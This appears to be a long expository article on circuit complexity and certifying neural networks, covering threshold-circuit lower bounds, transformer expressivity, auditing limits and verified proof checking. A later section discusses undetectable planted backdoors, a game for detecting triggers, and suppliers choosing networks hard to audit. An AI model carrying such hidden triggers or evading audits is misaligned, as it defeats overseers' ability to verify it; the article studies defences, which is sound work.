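Every problem of this type would then have a guessing algorithm that takes noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some of these problems can't be solved that quickly even with guessing. The assumption is therefore false.

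The second circuit is a checking circuit in which the guessed circuit is the network and the tests are its specification. A wrong proof might fail only one test out of 2ⁿ, and an estimate of the failure rate would miss that. Williams therefore uses a redundant format, called a probabilistically checkable proof, in which a wrong proof fails a large share of the tests. The algorithm then only has to distinguish a circuit that accepts every input from one that rejects at least half of them.

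The method also works for restricted types of circuit. Its first success was Williams's proof that NEXP is not contained in ACC. ACC is the class of functions computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number. Aaronson explains in *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating* that the core of the proof is an algorithm that decides whether an ACC circuit accepts at least one input, only slightly faster than exhaustive search.

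Lower bounds can in turn produce faster algorithms. Williams proved that if a guessing algorithm can estimate acceptance probabilities slightly faster than exhaustive search, then for every ε > 0 another can estimate them in time 2^(n^ε). The faster algorithm is guaranteed to work for infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily all, and it needs n^ε bits of extra information for each length.

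### A new lower bound at depth two

*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) applies the method to threshold circuits of depth 2. For every constant ε between 0 and 1, the paper gives a deterministic algorithm that estimates the acceptance probability of any such circuit with n^(2.5−ε) gates in time 2^(n−n^Ω(ε)), with an error that tends to zero as n grows. This implies that E^NP contains a function that no depth-2 threshold circuit with n^(2.5−ε) gates can compute.

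The previous records date from 2016. Kane and Williams set one, and Tamaki and the team of Alman, Chan and Williams set another.

| Result | Number of gates that is too few | Class of the hard function | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams | n^(1.5−ε) | P | Fixing random inputs |
| Tamaki; Alman, Chan and Williams | n^(2−ε) | E^NP | Counting accepted inputs exactly |
| Chen and colleagues | n^(2.5−ε) | E^NP | Estimating the acceptance probability |

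The new bound is the first above n² for the number of gates, but the older results still matter. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute Kane and Williams's hard function, which they also showed needs roughly n^2.5 wires. Alman, Chan and Williams's bound limits only the gates in the bottom layer, and it also covers circuits with further layers of AND and OR gates on top. Exact counting is also harder than estimation.

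### Fewer undecided gates

The new algorithm is easiest to follow when the top gate depends only on how many bottom gates output 1, as a majority gate does. The algorithms from 2016 replace this top gate with a randomly chosen polynomial modulo 2. If the polynomial's degree is somewhat below n, known techniques can count the accepted inputs faster than exhaustive search. For m bottom gates the degree is about √m, so these algorithms work only up to about n² gates.

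The √m comes from counting by sampling. Doubling the number of gates that fire in a random half of the m gates gives an estimate of how many fire in total. This estimate is usually off by at most about √m, so the polynomial only has to find the right count within a window of that width, which requires a degree of at most about √m. The count for the half comes from a random quarter in the same way, and so on.

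Chen and colleagues first reduce the number of gates that matter by leaving k = n^(ε/10) input bits free and fixing the rest. Each threshold gate then becomes constant except with probability O(k/√n), averaged over the choice of free bits and the values of the others. For example, a majority gate on 10,001 bits is not constant about 0.8% of the time if one bit is free, and about 8% if ten are.

To see why, start with every bit at 0 and switch the bits to 1 in random order, one at a time. If all the weights are positive, the gate's output changes at most once. Negative weights only reverse the roles of 0 and 1 for some bits. Leaving k bits free corresponds to k consecutive steps, and the gate is undecided only if its output changes during those steps. The number of 1s among random bits varies by about √n, so the k steps are equally likely to start at any of roughly √n places. The probability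 that the output changes during them is therefore at most about k/√n.

For a circuit with n^(2.5−ε) bottom gates, almost every setting of the fixed bits leaves at most n^(2−ε/2) gates undecided. The 2016 approach could handle each of the resulting circuits, but building a separate polynomial for each of the 2^(n−k) settings would take too long.

### A short list of polynomials

Chen and colleagues' main observation is that many settings can share the same polynomial. Suppose there are 1,000 bottom gates and that, under one setting, 600 always fire, 300 never fire, and 100 are undecided. Suppose also that a random half of the gates contains 310 of the 600 that always fire.

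If 335 gates in this half fire on some input, simple doubling gives an estimate of 670. But the algorithm has already identified 310 of those 335 as constant, so it only needs to double the other 25. The better estimate is 600 + 2 × 25 = 650. This is the simple estimate plus a correction of 600 − 2 × 310 = −20, and any remaining error comes only from the 100 undecided gates.

The setting affects the polynomial only through corrections like this one, which are whole numbers between −m and m. Two settings with the same corrections use the same polynomial, even if different gates fire. There are about 2 log n rounds of halving with one correction each, so there are at most n^(10 log n) combinations of corrections.

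The algorithm evaluates every polynomial on the list at all settings at once and stores the results in a table. It then looks up the right entry for each setting and averages the entries. The random halving needs only a short seed, so the algorithm can avoid random choices by trying every seed. Skipping the settings that leave too many gates undecided adds at most n^(−ε/3) to the error.

When the top gate is a general threshold gate, Chen and colleagues first approximate it by a sum of simpler pieces. Each piece depends on a constant number of counts of firing gates, so the same method applies.

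The result is useful as a theorem but not as a working estimator. The proof takes ε to be below 10⁻⁹, so for a million inputs the error n^(−ε/3) is above 0.99, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about a probability.

The last step turns the algorithm into a lower bound, using a sharper form of Williams's method from *Stronger Connections Between Circuit Analysis and Circuit Lower Bounds* (Chen and Williams, 2019) and later work by Bathie and Williams. An estimator is enough for this step if it can handle the XOR of two circuits, which outputs 1 when exactly one of them does, and the new algorithm can handle it.

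Chen and Williams also proved a lower bound for depth-2 networks with ReLU units and a real-valued output. For any small constant ε, there is a yes/no function, computable in nondeterministic time n^(log n), that no such network of polynomial size can approximate well. For infinitely many input lengths, each of these networks is off by more than ½ − ε on some input. A network that always outputs ½ is never off by more than ½, so at those lengths the worst-case error of a polynomial-size network is hardly any better.

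### Lower bounds at greater depth

Much less is known about deeper threshold circuits. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+2.42^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n input bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. At depth 10 with a million input bits, that is only about 0.2% more wires than input bits. In *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018), Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan proved that circuits with slightly more wires than input bits can't agree with parity on noticeably more than half of all inputs. Parity can't give a much stronger bound, because threshold circuits with n^(1+exp(−d)) wires can compute it.

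*Fooling Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Hatami, Hoza and colleagues, 2022) gives a pseudorandom generator for circuits of about this size. For every constant depth d, it works on circuits with up to n^(1+δ) wires, where δ is 2^(−O(d)), and uses seeds of O(n^(1−δ)) bits. Trying every seed gives a circuit's acceptance probability to within 2^(−n^δ). This needs no promise, but takes time 2^O(n^(1−δ)).

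### From "accepts two thirds" to "accepts almost all"

Solving the problem with the promise could also help solve the general problem. Error reduction can turn a circuit that accepts two thirds of its inputs into one that accepts almost all of them. An algorithm that needs the promise can then analyse the new circuit.

The simplest form of error reduction is a majority vote. The gate "x or y" rejects only 00, one of its four possible inputs. Suppose we take the majority output of three copies of the gate, each with its own two input bits. The majority is wrong when at least two copies receive 00, which happens for 10 of the 64 possible inputs.

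Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits accepts two thirds of its inputs. A majority vote among 101 copies, each with its own input, rejects only about 0.03% of inputs. But the combined circuit has 10,100 input bits, so it rejects about 2^10,088 inputs. At depth 2, Tell's theorem allows only 2^(n^0.9) rejected inputs, which is about 2^4,017 for n = 10,100. More copies don't help, because each one adds 100 input bits and reduces the share of rejected inputs by only a small factor.

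A better method reuses input bits. It starts with two 2-bit strings, a and b, and forms a third string that has a 1 wherever they differ. Each of the three copies of the gate then takes one of these strings as input, and the result is the majority of their outputs.

| Circuit | Input bits | Rejected inputs | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, "x or y" | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Vote on three separate strings | 6 | 10 | 15.6% |
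| Vote on a, b and their difference | 4 | 1 | 6.25% |

The last circuit rejects only when a and b are both 00, because if any two of the three strings are 00, so is the third. It rejects so few inputs partly because the gate happens to reject 00. If the gate rejected only 11, the same scheme would reject three of the 16 inputs.

A reliable scheme, which theorists call a sampler, has to work no matter which inputs the original circuit rejects. It turns n bits into a long list of overlapping inputs. For any given set of inputs, all but a few choices of the n bits produce a list in which the set's share is about the same as its share of all possible inputs. If the original circuit accepts two thirds of its inputs, a majority vote of its outputs on the list almost always accepts.

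### Tell's reduction

For threshold circuits, a sampler must use very few wires. Tell started from a construction by Trevisan that first encodes the n input bits with an error-correcting code. Each copy of the original circuit then reads its inputs from fixed positions in the encoded string. All the copies share one encoding, which saves many wires.

A direct version of this takes about n^3.01 wires, mostly because it needs about n³ copies of the original circuit. Tell found a way to select the positions that needs only about n^1.01 copies. He also designed a threshold circuit that computes the encoding with few wires. With these changes, the new circuit needs n^(1+O(1/d)) wires at depth d.

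Tell's algorithm for the problem with the promise handles only depth-d circuits with at most n^(1+2^(−10d)) wires. If someone could raise this limit to n^(1+O(1/d)) for the same number of exceptions, the algorithm could distinguish constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits that accept at least two thirds of their inputs from those that accept at most one third. For a circuit with m input bits, this would take time 2^(m^(1−Ω(1))), which is faster than exhaustive search but still far from polynomial. By the algorithmic method, this would prove that NEXP contains a problem outside TC0.

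The improved algorithm could even be much slower than the existing one. Tell's theorem allows it to take time 2^(n^(1/4^d)), whereas the existing algorithm runs in almost polynomial time. Progress therefore depends mainly on handling circuits with more wires.

Chen and Tell (2018), in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds*, showed that a smaller improvement would be enough. An algorithm that handled n^(1+1.61^(−d)) wires at every depth d of 9 or more would also separate NEXP from TC0. The existing algorithm handles n^(1+60^(−d)) wires for the same number of exceptions. At depth 10 with a million inputs, the target is about 12.5% more wires than inputs, while the existing limit allows less than one extra wire.

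Chen and Tell proved a similar result for lower bounds on some of the hardest functions that polynomial-size formulas can compute. If, for every constant c above 1, threshold circuits of every sufficiently large depth d need at least n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute these functions, then constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can't compute them.

For general circuits with B exceptions, an algorithm only modestly faster than trying 2B + 1 inputs would prove new circuit lower bounds. According to Tell, if B is polynomial in n and the algorithm runs in time B^0.99, then for every fixed k, some problem in NP has no circuits of size nᵏ.

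Tell also offers a possible explanation for why existing algorithms come so close to these targets without reaching them. Suppose that fixing some input bits makes small circuits constant on a large set of inputs. A sampler built from small circuits would then produce the same list for every input in that set and fail on all of them. Error reduction would therefore leave more exceptions than the algorithm can tolerate. The argument applies when neither the restriction nor the sampler is tailored to the circuit, so Tell suggests tailoring one of them to avoid the problem.

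### Hard to find does not mean impossible

A better deterministic estimator would imply that NEXP has problems without small circuits. Most theorists already believe this, so the implication isn't evidence against the estimator. NP-hardness, by contrast, is a reason to think that no fast exact verifier exists, because most theorists believe that P ≠ NP. The circuit implication does suggest that finding a better estimator and proving it correct will be difficult, because the same proof would settle a question that researchers haven't been able to answer in decades of work.

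Williams says his theorems don't rule out faster algorithms. He credits Mihai Pătraşcu with observing that one can't consistently believe both that strong lower bounds are far out of reach and that simple tricks should be enough to improve on exhaustive search.

In a 2019 talk, Chen and Tell cited a result of Impagliazzo and Wigderson that sufficiently strong circuit lower bounds would give every fast randomised decision algorithm a deterministic counterpart that runs in polynomial time. Many complexity theorists believe such lower bounds hold, so they expect efficient derandomization to be possible.

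Someone may already have written a fast deterministic estimator that is accurate on every threshold circuit. But without a proof of its accuracy, its output would not be a certificate, and nobody could use the estimator to prove a lower bound.

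## Whether the threshold-circuit results reach large networks

The algorithms in the last two sections apply to threshold circuits, whereas large networks pass graded numbers between their units. Threshold circuits can still reproduce most of these networks if the numbers have limited precision. The resulting circuits have far too many wires for Tell's algorithm. Chen and colleagues' newer algorithm works on densely wired circuits, but it would take almost as long as checking every input.

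### Graded units as threshold gates

Suppose a unit forms a weighted sum and rounds its output to 0, 1, 2 or 3, with larger sums giving larger outputs. Three threshold gates can replace it. All three use the unit's inputs and weights, but the first fires when the sum is large enough for an output of at least 1, the second for at least 2, and the third for 3. If the unit would have output 2, exactly two gates fire. The next layer gives each gate the weight it used to give the unit, so it receives the same total as before.

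If the network adds exactly before it rounds, the new circuit computes the same function at the same depth but is much larger. A unit with 8-bit outputs has 256 levels and becomes 255 gates, so each connection between two such units becomes 255 × 255 = 65,025 wires. A dense layer that joins 4,096 units to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million connections, which become about 1.1 trillion wires. Passing the numbers in binary would save most of these wires but add layers. Either way, the depth stays constant and the size stays polynomial, which is why Liu describes feedforward networks with a constant number of layers as essentially TC0 circuits.

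Units that don't round are harder to convert. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) studies sigmoid units, which output 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a weighted sum z. This output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a staircase of threshold gates only approximates it, and later layers can amplify the error. Suppose the network has depth d, size s and weights between −W and W, and its outputs for "yes" and "no" inputs are more than ε apart. The paper uses a 1994 proof by Maass, Schnitger and Sontag to show that a threshold circuit of the same depth and of size roughly (Ws)^d/ε computes the same function. With s = 10,000, W = 10 and ε = 0.01, the circuit's size is roughly 10¹² at depth 2 and 10⁵² at depth 10.

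Threshold circuits can be converted to sigmoid networks with almost no overhead. If we multiply every weight by a moderately large factor, each sigmoid unit's output is so close to 0 or 1 that the unit acts as a threshold gate.

Lower bounds on the number of wires in threshold circuits don't carry over to sigmoid networks. A depth-3 sigmoid network can compute the parity of n bits with O(n) wires, whereas threshold circuits of any constant depth need a number of wires that grows faster than n. The sigmoid network's first layer has a single unit, whose graded output encodes how many bits are 1. Each second-layer unit takes only that output as input and tests whether the count has reached a particular value, and the output unit combines the results.

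Tell's method of fixing most of the input bits would fail on this network, because parity is still parity (or its negation) on the bits that remain free, and no single threshold gate approximates it well. Sigmoid units also don't reliably become nearly constant when most of their inputs are fixed. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* instead proves its lower bounds by approximating sigmoid units with polynomials.

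It is unclear whether polynomial-size circuits of any depth can simulate sigmoid networks if the weights are unlimited and the gap between "yes" and "no" outputs can be arbitrarily small. This open question matters less for deployed networks because they store each weight in a few bits.

### Transformers with logarithmic precision

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, but its attention heads average over positions in the input, with weights that depend on the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate a transformer if each of its numbers has O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens (words or pieces of words).

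The limit on precision keeps the circuits small. A number with c × log₂ n bits can take only n^c values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can hold any function of it, such as an exponential. With n = 4,096 tokens and c = 1, the numbers have 12 bits and the table has 4,096 rows. An attention head must also add up one number per position, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Each layer of the transformer therefore becomes a constant number of layers of gates.

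The circuits are also uniform, meaning that a single algorithm with very little memory can print the circuit for each n. Without this condition, a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can solve, because the family doesn't need a finite description.

Later work extended the result. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) gives uniform circuits for transformers whose heads average only over the highest-scoring positions. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express any log-precision transformer. *Transformers in Uniform TC^0* (2024) allows far more precision than anyone would use in practice.

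All of these theorems show that transformers can do no more than threshold circuits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) discusses a conjecture that the converse is false, meaning that TC0 contains problems that such transformers can't solve. It also reports a 2025 result by London and Kanade that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates (the class AC0) can simulate transformers that have constant precision and round after every operation.

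The AC0 result could matter for certification because deployed models use a fixed number of bits (often 16 or 32) regardless of input length. Deterministic algorithms for AC0 are much better than those for TC0. Goldreich and Wigderson's method runs in polynomial time without a near-linear limit on wires, although it still needs a promise. A pseudorandom generator that Nisan published in 1991 also removes the need for a promise, but its seed length is a power of log n, with an exponent that grows with the circuit's depth. For 4,096 input bits, log₂ n is 12, and even an exponent of 10 would give a seed of about 60 billion bits, so trying every seed would take longer than trying every input.

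*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that these transformers can compute more functions when given pause tokens, which are dummy tokens that carry no text. In its construction, the extra positions represent the gates of a threshold circuit and the wires leading into them. An attention head averages the values on a gate's wires, and the transformer compares the result with the gate's threshold. With polynomially many pause tokens, log-precision transformers can compute everything in uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that can evaluate any threshold circuit written out in its input. Transformers can therefore compute the same functions as threshold circuits that are hard to analyse.

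### Answers written one token at a time

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Language models normally do this, since they produce one token, append it to the input and run again. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer run a constant number of times is still a TC0 circuit. But if the number of runs grows with the input, so does the depth of the whole computation. A model with 96 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 960,000 layers of computation in sequence.

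A standard example is multiplying a list of n permutations of five objects. A model that writes down the running product after each permutation does only one simple multiplication at a time. Repeatedly multiplying neighbours in pairs takes fewer rounds, about 7 for a list of 128, but the number of rounds still grows with n. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no TC0 circuit family can solve this problem.

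He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version with 60 possible permutations, using lists of 8 to 128 permutations. Models that wrote out the running products solved every length. When the researchers erased these intermediate tokens, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Models trained to answer directly did well only on lists short enough for their number of layers. In a separate test on mathematics problems, open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy when their reasoning was erased. Those results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on such problems.

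A problem that no shallow circuit solves on every input can still be easy on almost all inputs. He and colleagues therefore distinguish such problems from those where every shallow circuit fails on at least a constant fraction of inputs. Only the second kind rules out a shallow circuit that is correct on almost all inputs.

To apply a circuit algorithm to a model that writes T tokens, we would have to join T copies of the model into one deep circuit. (If the model chooses tokens at random, its random bits become extra inputs.) A shallow circuit can check a finished transcript, because it can test in parallel whether each token follows from the ones before it. But this doesn't give the failure fraction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and no randomness, only one in about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens matches what the model would write for a given input, so the checker rejects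 almost all transcripts whether or not the model works well.

Diffusion models, which refine a whole text over repeated steps instead of writing it from left to right, can also exceed constant depth. Liu proved that if the network computes the ideal refinement exactly, a constant number of steps is enough, so the model can solve only TC0 problems. Without that requirement, the model can simulate any computer program.

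### The theorems at 4,096 input bits

A circuit with 4,096 input bits, a dense first layer of 4,096 gates and one output gate has about 16.8 million wires. The theorems are asymptotic, so the figures for n = 4,096 are only an illustration.

| Method at depth 2 | Circuits covered | Exceptions allowed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell's main algorithm | At most 4,096 wires | About 2^1,783 | Almost polynomial |
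| Tell's depth-2 generator, with ε = 0.1 | About 114,000 wires | 2 | Almost polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to about a billion gates | Any number | Close to 2^4,096 |

The formula for Tell's main algorithm gives a limit of 4,096.03 wires, so the circuit can have only one wire per input bit. The permitted exceptions make up a fraction 2^(−2,313) of all inputs. The more general version of the theorem allows more wires if fewer exceptions are permitted, but even with no exceptions the limit would be about 4,700 wires. The depth-2 generator always requires the circuit to have fewer than 262,144 wires, a sixty-fourth of the number in the dense layer.

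Longer inputs barely raise the number of wires allowed per input bit. With a billion input bits, the main theorem allows about 20,000 more wires than input bits. It allows two wires per input bit only when the input reaches 2^1,048,576 bits. The limit is even tighter at greater depths, and large networks have dozens of layers.

The method also fails on a dense layer. Suppose the 4,096 first-layer gates compute majority-like functions with equal weights, and the algorithm leaves 41 of the input bits free. For about a quarter of the gates, or roughly 1,000, the fixed bits leave the sum close enough to the threshold that the free bits can often change the gate's output. The algorithm would normally fix the bits that feed these undecided gates, but each gate reads all 41 free bits, so none would be left free.

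Chen and colleagues' algorithm can handle dense wiring because it limits the number of gates rather than the number of wires. But its running time is 2^(n−n^Ω(ε)), where the exponent Ω(ε) is a small constant. Even if that constant were as large as one half, the algorithm would need about 2^4,032 steps instead of 2^4,096 for n = 4,096, and both numbers have more than 1,200 digits.

### Realistic inputs and written requirements

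Uniformly random bits almost never form realistic text or photographs, but we could put a generator in front of the checking circuit to turn them into realistic inputs. The combined circuit's failure rate on uniform bits would then equal the network's failure rate on the generator's outputs. However, the generator adds wires and layers. If it is a language model that writes one token at a time, its depth grows with the length of the text. The certificate also holds only for the generator's distribution of inputs.

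The specification also makes the circuit larger, though sometimes only slightly. Szász and colleagues add only one layer to compare the scores of an image classifier, and two threshold gates are enough to check binary addition. But if the specification requires parity, a separate circuit that computes the right answer by itself needs more wires than Tell's theorem allows when n is large.

Nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "the answer is harmless" as a circuit. Developers could train a second network to classify whether answers meet the requirement, and connect it to the first. The certificate would then show how often the second network classifies answers as acceptable. That network may make mistakes, and it may be as large as the first.

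### Pseudorandom functions and auditing

In 1997, Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. A pseudorandom function depends on a secret key. Someone without the key can query the function on chosen inputs but can't efficiently distinguish it from a function whose outputs are independent and random.

The key in their construction is a list of numbers, one for each input bit plus one extra. The function multiplies the extra number by the numbers whose bits are 1, then raises a fixed base to that product modulo a prime. For example, if the prime is 23, the base is 2, the extra number is 3 and the numbers for three input bits are 2, 5 and 7, then the input 101 gives the product 3 × 2 × 7 = 42, and 2⁴² leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Threshold circuits can multiply long lists of numbers in constant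 depth, so they can compute this function. With primes hundreds of digits long, telling its outputs from random ones would require solving a problem related to discrete logarithms that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

A black-box auditor could therefore query such a circuit on a million inputs and still do no better than chance at predicting its output on the next one. The auditor also couldn't tell that a small circuit was producing the outputs. If the cryptographic assumption holds, black-box methods that infer a network's general rule from its outputs must fail on some small threshold circuits.

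Random sampling still works, because estimating the failure fraction doesn't require predicting the output on any particular input. If a pseudorandom function outputs a single bit, a sample will correctly show that about half of the outputs are 1.

A white-box auditor can read the key from the weights, so pseudorandom functions on their own don't limit white-box auditing. Working out what a circuit does may still be hard for other reasons, such as NP-hardness or deliberate obfuscation.

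Pseudorandomness could also help with deterministic certification. If no circuit about as large as the checking circuit can distinguish a generator's outputs from random inputs, an auditor could average the checking circuit's results over all the generator's seeds. With 128-bit seeds this would take 2^128 runs, which is infeasible but far fewer than 2^4,096.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

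Sampling can't be expected to find a failure that affects only one input in 2⁵⁰. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study whether a defender can recognise such an input when the network receives it. They chose this setting because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain planted behaviour that no efficient auditor can detect by examining the network alone.

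They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

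The defender sees the function's full description. The order of the first two steps matters because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make the game impossible to win. For example, f could output 1 only on x*, and f* only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than one divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For single threshold gates with 4,096 input variables, it is 4,097.

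The defender uses random examples to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input, then compares this prediction with the actual output. The sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably misses the few inputs the attacker changed. For a single gate with 4,096 inputs and ε = 10⁻⁹, about 4.1 million examples give a prediction error of at most 0.1% and include a changed input about 0.4% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

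The same theorem covers large networks in principle. A network with a billion 16-bit weights belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at most 16 billion, so an ε of one in a trillion is small enough. But the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to learn such a network.

A defender with limited computing power can still win if the class is efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues also prove that efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits in general, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist, including an obfuscator, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. The proof puts no limit on the circuits' depth, so it doesn't settle the question for transformers with a fixed number of layers.

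Defence can also be easier than learning. For polynomial-size decision trees and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. They also describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in which a black-box defender tries to correct the answer instead of raising an alarm. This correction is efficient for functions close to linear or to a polynomial.

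### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The hardness proofs use circuits with a logical formula or a secret key built in, and it is not obvious why ordinary training would produce such circuits. A problem that is hard in the worst case can also still be easy in many cases, as Wurm points out for detecting backdoor triggers.

Successful training is some evidence of simplicity. If a network trained on examples gets 99.9% of new inputs right, the function it was trained to compute can't be pseudorandom on that distribution, because the network predicts it. The network agrees with that function on 99.9% of inputs, so most of its own behaviour is learnable too. But this argument doesn't cover the remaining 0.1%. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's ten faulty 10-bit addition models were almost perfect, yet they shared no errors on the held-out examples. A certificate for a very low failure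 fraction depends on how the network behaves on those remaining inputs.

Soltanalian's theorem on noisy weights shows that the slight randomness training leaves in a network's weights does not, in general, make the network easy to verify. The paper also outlines a parallel argument that replaces logical formulas with the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, so the result doesn't depend on a single construction.

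Difficulty can also come from the input. If a language model follows instructions accurately, a user can describe a hard circuit to it and ask for the circuit's output. Predicting the model's answers to such requests is about as hard as analysing the circuit, however simple the weights are. These requests may be rare enough to ignore in a certificate for typical users, but not in one that has to hold against an attacker.

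Limits on what shallow circuits can compute apply to every network in the class, including trained ones. Experiments by He and colleagues show the expected failures on lists of at most 128 permutations. But hardness results for analyzing networks establish only that some networks in the class are hard to analyze, so we need evidence about trained networks to know whether they are hard to analyze too.

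The most useful evidence would be a property that training reliably produces, that an auditor can check quickly, and that provably makes the failure fraction easy to compute. For methods like Tell's, researchers could fix most of the inputs to trained networks and measure how many units become nearly constant. If most do, and the rest depend on few of the free inputs, the networks are simpler than their number of wires suggests.

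Without a proof, researchers could still test an estimator on many trained networks whose failure fractions they know from large samples. The test would be more convincing if they fixed the method before training the networks, and if the method's compute grew slowly with network size. It should also include tasks with rare failures, since an estimator that always outputs zero would look accurate on networks that almost never fail. Success on networks with random weights would be weaker evidence, because training creates dependencies between weights that random networks lack.

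Good results on honestly trained networks wouldn't justify trusting a network from a supplier who wants to hide something, because that supplier can choose a network that is unusually hard to analyse. The evidence would have to include networks that people had deliberately made difficult to analyse.

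## Certificates that an auditor can check

A developer usually knows more about its network than an auditor does, and can use more computation. If the auditor doesn't trust the developer, the developer must provide a certificate that the auditor can check without redoing the work. Complexity theory separates the computation needed to find a proof from the computation needed to check it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP in these terms: the prover may take exponential time, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time.

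Some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety, but some tools can produce manageable proofs for small networks. Proofs can also be much shorter if the auditor makes random choices and accepts a tiny chance of being fooled.

### Marabou's proofs

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a specification. If none exists, it can output a proof in the form of a tree. Each branching point splits the search into two cases, such as a ReLU unit being off or on. At the end of each branch, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the proof lists multipliers which show that these constraints have no solution.

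Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution. Take the two inequalities

x − 2y − 1 ≥ 0 and −3x + 6y + 2 ≥ 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and adding the second cancels x and y and leaves −1 ≥ 0. So no x and y can satisfy both inequalities, and the multipliers 3 and 1 are the proof. Finding multipliers means solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A multiplier for an inequality can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

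Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, work through a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and outputs y = 2h₂ − h₁. The claim is that y never lies between 4 and 5. The proof splits on the second unit. In the branch where that unit is off, h₂ is 0, and the leaf adds up

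(2h₂ − h₁ − y) + 2(−h₂) + h₁ + (y − 4) = −4.

The first bracket is 0 by the definition of y, and the other terms can't be negative if h₂ = 0, h₁ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4. Their sum therefore can't be −4, so this branch contains no failing input. A similar leaf covers the branch where the unit is on. (The split isn't strictly necessary here, because h₂ is at most 1 and so y is at most 2.)

The checker recomputes the sum at each leaf and confirms that the two cases at each split cover every possibility. The tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves for n ReLU units, so checking takes exponential time in the worst case.

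The auditor also needs a reason to trust the checker. Desmartin and colleagues consider it nearly infeasible to verify a mature tool like Marabou directly, but a checker is a much smaller program. Marabou's original C++ checker, however, had not been proved correct and used floating-point arithmetic. A rounding error could turn a sum of 0 into a slightly negative number, and the checker would then accept a leaf without a valid proof.

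Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. They proved that whenever this checker accepts a tree, the original query has no solution. They ran it on 456 proofs about two small networks, a collision predictor with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32. The new checker and the original one both accepted every proof.

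| Average time per query | Collision predictor | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof with the verified checker takes more than four times as long as finding it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen for ease of verification. They also had to switch off some shortcuts that help Marabou handle larger networks, because they had not yet proved them sound. The proof of correctness starts from the equations Marabou works with, so the auditor must separately confirm that these equations describe the right network and specification. The equations also describe an ideal network that computes without rounding.

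### Certified counting for binarised networks

In a binarised network, every unit outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1. Such a network is a threshold circuit and has no rounding errors. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents tools that determine whether a binarised network has any failing inputs, or estimate how many it has. In both cases, the tools produce a proof that a separate program can check.

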